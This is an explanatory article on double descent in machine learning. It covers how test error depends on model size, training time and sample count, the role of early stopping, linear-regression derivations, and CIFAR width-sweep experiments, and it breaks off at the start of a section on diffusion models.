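# Double descent in model size, training time and sample count, and what early stopping does about each

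## What double descent is and the three quantities that produce it

Double descent is a pattern in machine learning in which a model's error on new data falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. The peak can appear as model size, training time or the number of training examples increases. Near the peak, increasing any of the three can make the model worse.

### Training error, test error and the U-shaped curve

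A training procedure takes $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and returns a predictor $h$, a function that assigns a label to any input. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction. In classification the loss is usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one; with numerical labels it is usually the squared difference. Training error is the average loss over the training examples,

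$$L_{\text{train}}(h) = \frac{\ell(h(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(h(x_n), y_n)}{n},$$

and test error is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source, $L(h) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X), Y)]$. Nobody can compute test error exactly, because nobody knows the source's full distribution, so researchers estimate it on labelled examples that they kept out of training.

For squared loss, test error splits into parts. Suppose each label is a true value $f(x)$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and imagine drawing many training sets of size $n$ and training a predictor $h_n$ on each. At a given input $x$, as Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, set it out,

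$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - h_n(x))^2] = (f(x) - \mathbb{E}h_n(x))^2 + \mathbb{E}[(h_n(x) - \mathbb{E}h_n(x))^2] + \sigma^2.$$

The first term is the squared bias, the squared distance between the average predictor and the truth. The second term, the variance, measures how much the predictor changes from one training set to another. No predictor can remove the last term.

A straight line fitted to a curved relationship has high bias and low variance, because it misses the curve in much the same way whichever sample it is fitted to. A more flexible model follows the curve better, but it also fits the random quirks of its training set. On the classical view, as models get larger, bias at first falls faster than variance grows, and later variance grows faster than bias falls, so test error plotted against model size is U-shaped. The practical lesson in textbooks was to aim for the bottom of the U and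 distrust any model with zero training error.

The equation above is exact, but it implies the U only if variance keeps growing with model size, which it does not always do. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls "trade-off" a misnomer for this reason and notes that ensembles (averages over several models) can have both low bias and low variance.

### The second descent and its history

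The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model and its training procedure can just fit every training example. A model is underparameterized well below this threshold and overparameterized well above it. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. As a rough rule, a model with a single output needs about $n$ parameters to fit $n$ examples, and a model with $K$ classes needs about $n \times K$. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) uses this rule to estimate that a network might need a billion parameters to interpolate ImageNet, an image collection with about a million examples and a thousand classes. Wilson, however, considers parameter counts a poor proxy for complexity in general.

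Belkin and colleagues found that test error follows the classical U up to the threshold, peaks there, then falls again as the model grows, typically below the lowest point of the U. Every model past the threshold has zero training error, so training error cannot explain why some of them predict better than others. They proposed that larger models predict better because they can represent more of the functions that pass through all the data, including smoother ones, and common training methods tend to produce the smooth ones.

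Belkin and colleagues, whose paper gave double descent its name, also suggested why earlier researchers might have overlooked the pattern. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) corrected this account by tracing the pattern to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues saw the peak in experiments that trained linear classifiers on growing numbers of artificial samples. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved for particular settings, in the limit of very many features, that prediction improves as soon as one moves away from the point where samples and features are equal in number. Duin published similar curves for real data in 2000, this time against the number of features. Wilson's list of precursors adds work by LeCun and colleagues in 1991 and by Bös and colleagues in 1993. The paper by Belkin and colleagues, which appeared in a journal in 2019, extended the evidence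 to small neural networks and to random forests, which average many decision trees. Later that year *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) reported the pattern in modern deep networks and treated model size, training time and sample count together.

### One error, three inputs

Test error can be written as a function $E(p, t, n)$ of model size $p$, training time $t$ and the number of training examples $n$, with everything else about the data and training procedure fixed. Each form of double descent is a curve of $E$ against one of these inputs, with the other two held constant.

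Model-size double descent is the peak in $E$ as $p$ grows. Belkin and colleagues described this form, and it is what people usually mean by "double descent" alone. The experimenter trains models of increasing size on the same data, normally to completion, meaning for a fixed, very large number of steps without early stopping.

Training-time double descent, which the literature calls epoch-wise double descent, needs only one model and one data set. The experimenter tracks test error as $t$ grows, usually counting $t in epochs, or passes through the training set. A single run yields the whole curve, whereas the other two forms need a separate run for every point.

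Sample-count double descent, called sample-wise double descent in the literature, is the peak in $E$ as $n$ grows while the model and the procedure stay the same. Vallet and colleagues saw this form in 1989. It is probably the least intuitive form, because adding data can raise $E$.

Double descent in model size and in training time are closely related. OpenAI's summary of the 2019 paper plots test error against model size and number of training steps. Varying the size at a fixed number of steps gives model-size double descent, and varying the steps at a fixed size gives the training-time form. Error is high where models can just barely fit the training set, and a model can reach that point by being larger or by training for longer. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, seem to show the same trade-off. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion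 Models* (2026), the error peak across model widths appears only after enough training, then moves towards narrower models as training continues. Unlike in classifiers, though, the second fall in error does not last, because every sufficiently expressive diffusion model eventually drifts back towards memorizing its training data.

The height of the peak depends heavily on label noise, the share of training labels that the experimenter has deliberately replaced with wrong ones. OpenAI describes the peak as most prominent with added label noise and as smaller and easy to miss without it, so many of the best-known curves come from data with added noise.

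### Effective model complexity

To put the three forms on one scale, Nakkiran and colleagues introduced effective model complexity, or EMC. It is the largest number of samples on which a training procedure reaches near-zero training error, on average over random training sets. In symbols, for a procedure $T$, a data source $D$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$,

$$\mathrm{EMC}_{D,\epsilon}(T) = \max\{\, n : \mathbb{E}_{S \sim D^n}[L_S(T(S))] \le \epsilon \,\},$$

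where $S$ is a training set of $n$ examples from $D$, $T(S)$ is the predictor that the procedure returns, and $L_S$ is that predictor's training error on $S$.

The "procedure" includes the architecture, the optimizer, the number of steps and any regularization, meaning anything that restrains the fit. EMC therefore depends on more than the number of parameters. It rises when the network gets wider, but also when the same network trains for longer or with weaker weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. EMC also depends on the data. Label noise lowers it, even when the procedure stays the same, because randomly wrong labels are harder to fit than correct ones.

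The 2019 hypothesis compares EMC with $n$. It applies to neural networks that learn to predict labels from $n$ samples, and it has three regimes:

- If EMC is far below $n$, any change to the procedure that raises EMC will lower test error.
- If EMC is close to $n$, a change that raises EMC may lower test error or raise it.
- If EMC is far above $n$, any change that raises EMC will again lower test error.

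The hypothesis makes definite predictions only when EMC is far below or far above $n$. In between, test error may rise or fall, so a peak is possible there but not guaranteed. The hypothesis also doesn't define "far", so a rise in test error at a moderate distance from $n$ could count as a counterexample or as a sign that the middle regime is wide. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, call the EMC account intuitive but descriptive, and hard to prove or to test directly. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, argue instead that the training-time peak arises because different parts of a network learn at different speeds.

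OpenAI offered an intuition for why test error peaks when EMC is about equal to $n$. At this threshold, effectively only one model fits the training data, and forcing it to fit even slightly wrong labels ruins its overall shape. Past the threshold, many models fit, some of them good, and stochastic gradient descent (the standard training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps using small batches of data) tends to find the good ones. OpenAI said it did not yet know why. Theorists have since explained the peak in simple models, mostly linear ones, but as of November 2026 Cheng and Spiegel still describe the cause as not well understood in full generality.

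Model size and training time both change EMC, while the sample count changes the $n$ that EMC is compared with. A hypothetical procedure that can fit at most 10,000 examples is underparameterized when given 50,000. We can bring it to the threshold by enlarging the network or training it for longer until its EMC reaches 50,000, or by leaving the procedure alone and discarding 40,000 examples. With only 2,000 examples, the same procedure would be overparameterized, and collecting more data would move it *towards* the threshold. Growing the model or training it for longer therefore crosses from the underparameterized side to the overparameterized side, and adding data crosses the other way. The physicists of the early 1990s used a version of this idea when they plotted error against $n/N$, the ratio of samples to features. EMC in effect replaces $N$ with a quantity that can be measured for a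 deep network.

The three regimes describe what happens when the procedure changes and $n$ stays fixed, so they do not directly compare test error at different sample counts. According to OpenAI, adding samples lowers the whole curve of test error against model size, but also moves its peak towards larger models, because more data takes a larger model to fit. A model well past the old peak may therefore be at the new one. Its error rises if the shift in the peak outweighs the lowering of the curve at that model size, and the hypothesis alone does not determine whether it does.

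### Two meanings of early stopping

Early stopping means ending training before the procedure has fitted the data as closely as it can. The traditional argument for it, which Heckel and Yilmaz summarize, is that each training step reduces bias and increases variance, so a well-chosen stopping point keeps both moderate. A procedure that stops sooner can fit fewer samples, so its EMC is lower. Belkin and colleagues observe that practitioners typically stop as soon as their estimate of test error fails to improve, which makes the peak hard to see. This partly explains why the peak went unnoticed for so long in neural networks.

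Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that practitioners should no longer expect double descent under the regularization they normally use, including early stopping. They suggest this may be why studies of how language models improve with scale generally do not show it. Another possible reason is that many large language models, as Wilson notes, are not overparameterized.

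The term "early stopping" covers two different things, however. One is a rule that a practitioner can run. At the end of each epoch, the program measures error on a validation set, labelled examples kept out of training and used to choose settings. Under a patience rule, training ends once validation error has failed to improve for a set number of epochs, called the patience. If the program has saved checkpoints (copies of the weights), it can then roll back to the best one. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) therefore treats early stopping as a simple way to select the number of epochs. In an example from *Keeping Deep Learning Models in Check* (2024), training with a patience of 20 epochs stops at epoch 70 and returns the model from epoch 50. With a patience of 40, the same run continues to epoch 140 and returns the model from epoch 100, which has a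 lower validation loss.

Optimal early stopping means taking the checkpoint with the lowest test error of the entire run, however late it comes. Finding it requires training to the end and knowing the test error at every point, so practitioners can only approximate it, by completing the run and choosing the checkpoint with a validation set. Unlike a patience rule, optimal early stopping can never do worse than training to completion, because the final checkpoint is among the candidates.

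With training-time double descent, early stopping can end a run too soon. Suppose validation error reaches its first minimum at epoch $a$, rises, and does not drop below that minimum until epoch $b$. A patience shorter than $b - a$ ends the run before the improvement arrives. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, note that the usual patience is fairly small and so will probably catch only the first descent. If the second descent never gets below the first minimum, stopping there gives up no improvement in validation error. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) recommends choosing a suitably large patience, which is sensible, but at epoch $a$ nobody knows what $b$ will be or whether the error will ever drop below the first minimum.

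## Linear regression with 1,000 features: how adding samples can raise the error

Linear regression is about the simplest setting in which more data can make a model worse, and a few lines of algebra give the whole curve of error against sample count. Nakkiran (2019) worked through the case of 1,000 features in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*. Nakkiran acknowledges that the calculations were not new, but most theorists had varied the size of the model rather than fixing it and varying the number of samples, as Nakkiran did.

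### The set-up

Each input $x$ has $d = 1{,}000$ features, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise, $y = \langle x, \beta \rangle + \eta$. The true weights $\beta$ have norm 1 (their squares add up to 1), and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$. The signal therefore has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.01, so the data are fairly clean.

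The learner stacks $n$ inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and looks for weights $\hat\beta$ that minimize $\|X\hat\beta - y\|^2$. If $n$ is at least $d$, there is one solution. If $n$ is smaller, infinitely many weight vectors fit every label exactly, and the test error depends on which one the learner picks. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) explains that gradient descent from zero weights converges to the one with the smallest norm. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs, so the weights stay in the span of those inputs, and the only exact fit in that span is the smallest one. Statisticians call this method minimum-norm least squares and write its solution as $\hat\beta = X^\dagger y$, where $X^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $X$.

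The method can fit any 1,000 examples but not many more, so its EMC is about 1,000 and the interpolation threshold is at $n = d$. Because the features are independent with variance 1, test error equals $\|\hat\beta - \beta\|^2 + \sigma^2$. The first term is the excess error, which is exactly 1 for a model that always predicts zero.

### The error formula and its numbers

Take $n$ below $d$ and substitute $y = X\beta + \eta$ into the solution:

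$$\hat\beta = X^\dagger X \beta + X^\dagger \eta.$$

The matrix $X^\dagger X$ projects $\beta$ onto the span of the training inputs. The fit therefore recovers the part of $\beta$ inside the span, misses the part outside it, and adds an error $X^\dagger\eta$ that comes from fitting the noise. That error lies inside the span, at right angles to the missed part, so by Pythagoras

$$\|\hat\beta - \beta\|^2 = \underbrace{\|\beta - X^\dagger X\beta\|^2}_{\text{missed signal}} + \underbrace{\|X^\dagger\eta\|^2}_{\text{fitted noise}}.$$

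The span is a random $n$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space. On average it contains a fraction $n/d$ of the squared length of $\beta$, and the remaining fraction, $1 - n/d$, is the missed signal.

The fitted noise averages $\sigma^2$ times the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $(XX^T)^{-1}$. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) give the exact value of this average in *Two models of double descent for weak features*. Each diagonal entry is 1 divided by the squared length of the part of one sample that lies outside the span of the others. That part lies in a space of $d - n + 1$ dimensions, and for normal features the average of the reciprocal is $1/(d-n-1)$. Summing the $n$ entries gives $\sigma^2 n/(d-n-1)$, or approximately $\sigma^2 n/(d-n)$ when $d$ is large.

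Above the threshold the training inputs span the whole space, so the fit misses no signal. Samples and features swap roles in the trace, which becomes approximately $d/(n-d)$. Altogether,

$$\text{excess error} \approx \begin{cases} \left(1 - \dfrac{n}{d}\right) + \sigma^2\,\dfrac{n}{d-n} & \text{if } n < d, \\[2ex] \dfrac{\sigma^2}{n/d - 1} & \text{if } n > d. \end{cases}$$

| Samples $n$ | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Excess error |
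|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0 | unbounded | unbounded |
| 1,053 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Below the threshold, the excess error is lowest at $n = (1-\sigma)d$, which is 900 samples here. Adding 90 samples makes the excess error about five times as large, and it takes another 63 to bring it back down to its value at 900. Between 990 and 1,010 samples, the fitted model predicts worse than a model that always predicts zero.

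This peak occurs only with noise. When $\sigma = 0$, the excess error falls linearly with $n$ and reaches zero at $n = d$. If $\sigma$ is 1 or more, minimum-norm least squares never has a lower error for $n < d$ than setting every coefficient to zero.

The approximation slightly underestimates the average error near the peak. The exact average is 1.11 at $n = 990$ and infinite at 999, 1,000 and 1,001 samples. Each training set still gives a finite error, but very large errors are common enough that the average over more and more training sets doesn't converge to a finite value. Nakkiran's simulated curve has a finite peak because it averages only 50 trials.

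At some sample counts, adding data raises the error for nearly all training sets, not only on average. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (Li, Xie and Wang, 2020) calculates how much the error varies from one training set to another, and draws 95% confidence bands for a model with 100 features. For some pairs of sample counts below 100, the whole band for the larger count lies above the band for the smaller one.

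Bias and variance still trade off in this example, but with the number of samples playing the role usually played by model size. Nakkiran gives squared bias as $(1-n/d)^2$ and variance as $(n/d)(1-n/d) + \sigma^2 n/(d-n)$. From 900 to 990 samples, squared bias falls from 0.01 to almost zero while variance rises from 0.18 to 1.00. (Hastie and colleagues hold the inputs fixed and redraw only the noise, so they count all of the missed signal as bias.) Bias cannot rise as $n$ grows here, because another sample can only enlarge the span of the samples. Nakkiran notes that bias can rise when the true relationship is not linear.

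### Near-zero singular values

The trace formula gives the size of the peak, but singular values make the cause easier to see. Any data matrix $X$ splits the weight space into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value $s$ that measures how strongly the training inputs vary along it. Let $b$ be the component of the true weights along one direction. The training data amount to a single measurement of it, $sb + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. To recover $b$, least squares divides by $s$ and gets

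$$b + \frac{\varepsilon}{s}.$$

Fitting multiplies the noise by $1/s$, so the squared error along this direction averages $\sigma^2/s^2$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $s = 0.1$, the error along this direction has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the norm of the entire true weight vector. Errors this large come from directions where $s$ is small but not zero. Where $s = 0$, the training inputs do not vary, so the weights stay at zero and the noise adds no error.

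Such values appear when $n$ is close to $d$. Nakkiran explains this with a simplified case. Suppose the learner has 999 mutually perpendicular samples, each of length $\sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 32$, which is typical for a random input here. All 999 singular values are then 32. A new random sample also has length of about 32, but the old samples span 999 of the 1,000 dimensions, and the new sample's component outside that span has a length of only about 1. The learner now has only an extremely weak measurement along the last direction, and the smallest singular value drops from 32 to below about 0.7. In real data it is even smaller, because the earlier samples are not perpendicular.

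For a large random matrix with $n$ samples and $d$ features, the Marchenko–Pastur law places the singular values between roughly $|\sqrt{d} - \sqrt{n}|$ and $\sqrt{d} + \sqrt{n}$. With 1,000 features, the smallest singular value is therefore about 9.3 for 500 samples, 1.6 for 900 and 0.16 for 990, then rises to 13 for 2,000. Advani and Saxe (2017) used this law to explain overtraining in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*.

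Other papers describe the same cause of the peak in slightly different terms. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) ties the peak to the inverse of the smallest singular value, while *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) ties it to the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest non-zero one. The choice of measure hardly matters in Nakkiran's example, because the largest singular value only grows from about 54 to 63 between 500 and 1,000 samples.

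Each extra sample reduces the missed signal by $1/d$, or 0.001. Nakkiran shows that it also increases the trace, by an amount inversely proportional to the squared length of the part of the new sample outside the span of the existing samples. That squared length is about $d - n$, and the fitted noise rises by about $\sigma^2 d/(d-n)^2$. At 500 samples this increase is 0.00004, far less than the reduction in missed signal. At 900 it is 0.001, which cancels the reduction, and at 990 it is 0.1, a hundred times the reduction.

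### Why stopping early removes the peak

All of this assumes that gradient descent runs until it converges. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, solved for the weights at every earlier moment, treating gradient descent as a continuous process with infinitely small steps. Choose the unit of time so that the weights change at the rate $X^T(y - X\hat\beta)$. Along a direction with singular value $s$, the fitted weight $w$ then obeys

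$$\frac{dw}{dt} = s\,(sb + \varepsilon - sw), \qquad w(0) = 0,$$

and the solution is

$$w(t) = \left(1 - e^{-s^2 t}\right)\left(b + \frac{\varepsilon}{s}\right).$$

At time $t$, training has therefore multiplied the noise by $(1 - e^{-s^2t})/s$ instead of $1/s$. To find the largest value this factor can take, set $u = s\sqrt{t}$ and rewrite it as

$$\frac{1 - e^{-s^2 t}}{s} = \sqrt{t}\;\frac{1 - e^{-u^2}}{u}.$$

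The fraction on the right peaks at about 0.64, when $u$ is about 1.12, so the factor never exceeds about $0.64\sqrt{t}$, however small $s$ is. For very small $s$, the factor is approximately $st$, which goes to zero as $s$ does. The directions that greatly raise the fully trained model's error hardly affect a model stopped early, because training has barely begun to fit them.

Stopping early also leaves a share $e^{-s^2t}$ of the true weight $b$ unlearned. In the 1,000-feature example, $b^2$ averages only 0.001 per direction. Fitting a direction completely adds $0.01/s^2$ of error from noise, so on average it reduces the total error only if $s$ is above about 3.2. With 500 samples, every direction is above this threshold, and stopping early gains almost nothing. With 1,000 samples, about 64 directions fall below it, by the Marchenko–Pastur law. Leaving them entirely unlearned would add only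 0.064 to the excess error, whereas fitting them completely would leave it unbounded.

Each direction has its own ideal stopping time, so no single time is ideal for all of them. The best single time can be compared with the best ridge penalty (the name for weight decay in linear regression). Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) that the best ridge penalty removes the peak in this setting. Ali and colleagues proved that the lowest error along the training path, averaged over random true weights, is between 1 and 1.22 times that of the best ridge penalty. A formula from Advani and Saxe puts the best ridge excess error at about 0.155 with 900 samples and 0.095 with 1,000. With well-timed stopping, the excess error is therefore at least 0.155 at 900 samples and at most 0.116 at 1,000, so it falls over the range where the fully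 trained model's error rises sharply.

The stopping time in the proof by Ali and colleagues is $\|\beta\|^2/(d\sigma^2)$, which is 0.1 in the units used here and doesn't depend on $n$. Convergence takes a time of order $1/s^2$ for the smallest $s$, or about 40 with 990 samples. The worst overfitting therefore sets in hundreds of times later than the good stopping point, which leaves a wide margin for stopping late. In Advani and Saxe's plots of test error against the ratio of samples to features, the spike near a ratio of 1 grew with training time.

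In practice nobody knows $\sigma$ or $\|\beta\|$ in advance, so the stopping point has to be found with a validation set. This is relatively easy here because test error in Advani and Saxe's curves falls once during training and then rises. However, features learned at very different speeds can make it fall a second time. The starting weights also need to be small, because below the threshold training never changes the weights along directions with $s = 0$, and any random starting values there remain as error.

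### When the model uses only some of the features

The same formula explains the model-size peak, which can occur even without noisy labels. Suppose the label depends on $D$ independent features but the model uses only $p$ of them. The omitted features still affect the label, and the model's features carry no information about them, so their contribution acts as noise in the fit. Hastie and colleagues show that the earlier error formulas still hold if one adds the sum of the omitted features' squared weights to $\sigma^2$, and then adds the same sum to the resulting error. If the features are correlated, the model can predict part of the omitted features' contribution from the features it has, and only the remainder acts as noise.

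A model with 1,000 features can therefore have the same sample-count peak as in the table even with clean labels, if it misses signal with a variance of 0.01. Early stopping limits the error in the same way, since the cap of $0.64\sqrt{t}$ applies whatever the source of the noise.

For the model-size version, fix $n$ and let $p$ grow. Belkin, Hsu and Xu choose the $p$ features at random. With $\|\beta\| = 1$ and no label noise, the average test error for $p \le n - 2$ is

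$$\left(1 - \frac{p}{D}\right)\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right).$$

Adding features shrinks the missing signal in the first bracket but brings the model closer to the threshold, where the second bracket diverges. Take $D = 100$ features and $n = 40$ samples. The error is 1 with no features, 1.6 with 20 and 24 with 38. It is infinite from 39 to 41, then falls to 2.8 with 50 features and 0.6 with all 100. The largest model has the lowest error, even though it has 2.5 times as many weights as samples.

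Strictly speaking, this curve has only one descent, because the features are selected at random and the error rises from the first one. If the modeller adds features in order of importance, the error first falls steeply, and the best model is small. Belkin, Hsu and Xu illustrate this with squared weights proportional to $1/j^2$ for the $j$-th feature and a noise variance of 0.04. Their formula gives a minimum test error of about 0.12 at 14 features, compared with 0.67 with all 100. They conclude that very large models make sense when useful features are plentiful but individually too weak to pick out, and less so when a scientist can choose the features carefully.

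Hastie and colleagues found another case where large models do best. If every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables, each extra feature helps average out the noise. Test error then keeps falling past the threshold and approaches its minimum as the number of features goes to infinity. So the peak at $p = n$ is common to these linear models, but whether the second descent ends below the first depends on how the signal is spread over the features.

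The peak does not require normally distributed features either. Belkin, Hsu and Xu also proved that the error is infinite around $p = n$ in a noise-free model built from waves of different frequencies. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (Xu, Shen and Zhao, 2026) derives error bounds that hold at finite sizes and include label noise for models of this kind.

In all these examples the features are fixed before training starts. A neural network behaves like such a model only when training barely changes its weights, a regime called lazy training. Networks usually learn their features as they train, and Hastie and colleagues warn that this could significantly change the behavior of a model that fits its training data exactly.

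## Image classifiers of increasing width: double descent in model size

A network that learns its features during training may not behave like a linear model, so researchers look for a peak in test error by training many networks of different sizes. Belkin and colleagues had done this with small networks. In 2019, Nakkiran and colleagues did it with the kind of convolutional network then standard in image recognition, and in many settings test error peaked at the interpolation threshold.

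### The 2019 experiments

The images came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images each. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and CIFAR-100 has 100, so CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class.

Nakkiran and colleagues trained variants of ResNet18, a widely used 18-layer network with shortcut connections that skip some layers, and plain 5-layer convolutional networks (CNNs). Convolutional layers scan an image with small filters, and the number of filters sets the width. In both families, a network of width $k$ has $k$ filters in its first stage and $2k$, $4k$ and $8k$ in the later ones. The standard ResNet18 has $k = 64$. Each filter takes input from every filter in the previous layer, so the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width. The 5-layer CNN has a little over $378k^2$ weights, or about 39,000 at width 10 and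 1.6 million at width 64.

The experimenters trained every network to completion. Some runs used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, for 4,000 epochs. Others used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for 500,000 steps, or about 1,280 epochs at 128 images per step. Label noise ranged from 0 to 20%. The labels were corrupted only once, before training, so a mislabelled image kept the same wrong label throughout the run and the network could memorize it.

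With 15% label noise on CIFAR-10, the test error of the ResNet18s fell as the networks got wider, rose to a peak where they were just wide enough to fit the training set, and then fell again. The peak came at a width far below 64, the width of the standard ResNet18. The 5-layer CNNs behaved similarly, and the pattern appeared with both optimizers.

### What moves the peak, and what flattens it

Adding label noise raises the peak in test error and moves it towards wider networks, because noise lowers EMC. Without added noise, the test error of the ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 only plateaued around the threshold, where extra width temporarily stopped helping but did little harm. On CIFAR-100, both families had a peak even with clean labels.

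Nakkiran and colleagues suspected that the underlying cause is a mismatch between the model and the data, and that label noise contributes by making this mismatch worse. Linear regression supports this view, since signal that a linear model cannot express affects the fit just as noise does. CIFAR-100 probably contains more signal that the model cannot express than CIFAR-10 does, because it has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images per class. The experiments did not isolate this cause, however.

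Data augmentation also moves the peak towards wider networks. At every pass, the network gets a randomly shifted or mirrored version of each image with the label unchanged, so it has many versions of each image to fit instead of one. In 5-layer CNNs trained with and without augmentation, the threshold and the peak moved together. A width that is safely past the peak without augmentation may therefore be at the peak with it.

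Later experiments mostly agree. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also found that label noise strengthens the peak and shifts it to the right, but concluded that a peak at the threshold is not universal in deep learning. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), the error of CNNs on CIFAR-10 peaks at about 8 channels, where the networks begin to fit the training data, and then falls steadily as they grow to 4.15 million weights. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 2 to 10,000 units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found the descent past the threshold but no peak. Perhaps digits with clean labels are so easy to classify that too little misfit remains to produce a visible peak.

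Cheng and Spiegel repeated the 5-layer CNN experiment in November 2026, training eight networks at each of 13 widths from 1 to 64. With 20% label noise, the peak reappeared near the threshold. Their noise was slightly milder than in 2019 because a replaced label could be any of the ten classes, including the right one, so only about 18% of the labels were wrong. They also trained networks on entirely random labels and measured cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The best possible prediction for random labels gives each class a probability of 10%, which yields a cross-entropy of 2.30. At the peak, at width 14, the trained networks averaged 8.66 because they made confident predictions about random labels.

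Averaging the predictions of several networks removes much of the peak. With 20% noise, Cheng and Spiegel averaged the predicted probabilities of independently trained networks. With few networks in the average, error still rose between widths 8 and 10, but with 32 or more networks it never rose with width. On random labels, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak without removing it. All these networks shared one training set and differed only in their starting weights and batch order. At the threshold, these differences evidently have a large effect on a network's predictions, so part of the peak is variance unrelated to the choice of training images.

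### Optimal early stopping and the CIFAR-100 exception

When Nakkiran and colleagues compared the networks under optimal early stopping, the peak usually disappeared. Early stopping limits how much a network can amplify noise, as it does in linear regression. It can also keep EMC well below $n$, where extra width should help.

The exception was the ResNet18s trained on clean CIFAR-100 with data augmentation and Adam, where the peak remained even when each network was stopped at its best epoch. Nakkiran and colleagues left the reason open. Early stopping may help little when all the labels are correct. If a network keeps improving until it has almost fitted the training set, its best checkpoint is close to the threshold, so early stopping does not keep it away from the peak.

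Any rule that a practitioner can run will at best find the same checkpoints, so early stopping alone cannot guarantee that a wider network is at least as good as a narrower one. It is still a sensible default. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) concluded that larger models with early stopping generally beat smaller ones when there is enough labelled data and little label noise.

### Choosing a width with a parameter sweep

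A parameter sweep deals with the peak more directly. The practitioner trains networks over a range of widths, measures each one's error on a validation set and keeps the best. The peak then wastes only the computing time spent on the discarded networks. The sweep works whether or not early stopping removes the peak, and it doesn't require a theory that predicts where the threshold lies.

Choosing the width by validation error can fail badly if the range of widths ends at the threshold. Up to that point the validation errors follow the classical U-shaped curve, with no sign of a second descent. In the linear example with 40 samples and 100 features, which is an extreme case, a sweep that ended at 38 features would lead us to pick the model with no features, whose average error is 1, and miss the full model, whose error is 0.6.

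If the widest network in the sweep still makes mistakes on the training set, or has only just stopped making them, the sweep has not gone far enough, and much wider networks may be better. This check has to use the final training procedure, because extra data and augmentation both change the width at which training error reaches zero. Narrow networks belong in the sweep as well, since the first minimum in test error is sometimes the lower of the two.

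Validation labels usually come from the same source as training labels, so they contain mistakes too. For choosing by error rate, this does little harm. Suppose that a share $\eta$ of the validation labels has been replaced with random classes, out of $K$ in total. A classifier with true error $e$ then has an expected measured error of

$$(1-\eta)\,e + \eta\,\frac{K-1}{K}.$$

With 20% noise and ten classes, this equals $0.8e + 0.18$. The better network still has the lower expected error, but the gap between any two networks shrinks by a fifth. Cheng and Spiegel, who give this formula, note that no such relation holds for cross-entropy. Selecting a network from a sweep by cross-entropy on noisy labels may therefore give a different result from selecting on clean labels.

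Their 448 main training runs and 48 longer checks took about 145 hours on H100 graphics processors, or less than 20 minutes per run on average. At that rate, training one network at each of 13 widths takes about 4 hours. The number of calculations per training step grows roughly with the square of the width, so the network of width 64 accounts for about half of the calculations in such a sweep. Adding a network of width 128 would triple the total. Running time grows more slowly than the number of calculations because small networks leave much of a modern processor idle. The main runs took between 7 and 63 minutes.

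A joint sweep over width and epochs needs only one run per width, because a long run passes through all the earlier stopping points. A program can compare them by measuring validation error after every epoch and saving the best checkpoint, and the measurements add only a few per cent to the compute. The total compute depends mainly on the length of the runs. Cheng and Spiegel trained for the equivalent of 512 epochs. Training for 4,000 epochs, as in the 2019 experiments, would take almost eight times as long, or about 30 hours for the same 13 widths.

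This shortcut depends on how the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, changes during training. Many schedules reduce it almost to zero over a planned number of epochs. At epoch 200 of a 4,000-epoch run, the steps are then still large, and the network may predict worse than one whose whole schedule lasted 200 epochs. With such a schedule, each training length needs its own run, which multiplies the computation required.

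### Diffusion models: a second descent that ends too high

In a sweep over fully trained diffusion models of different sizes, a small network can perform best even if the sweep extends far past the threshold. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, published in September 2026, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on small greyscale photographs of faces. Each network received images with added noise and learned to predict the noise.

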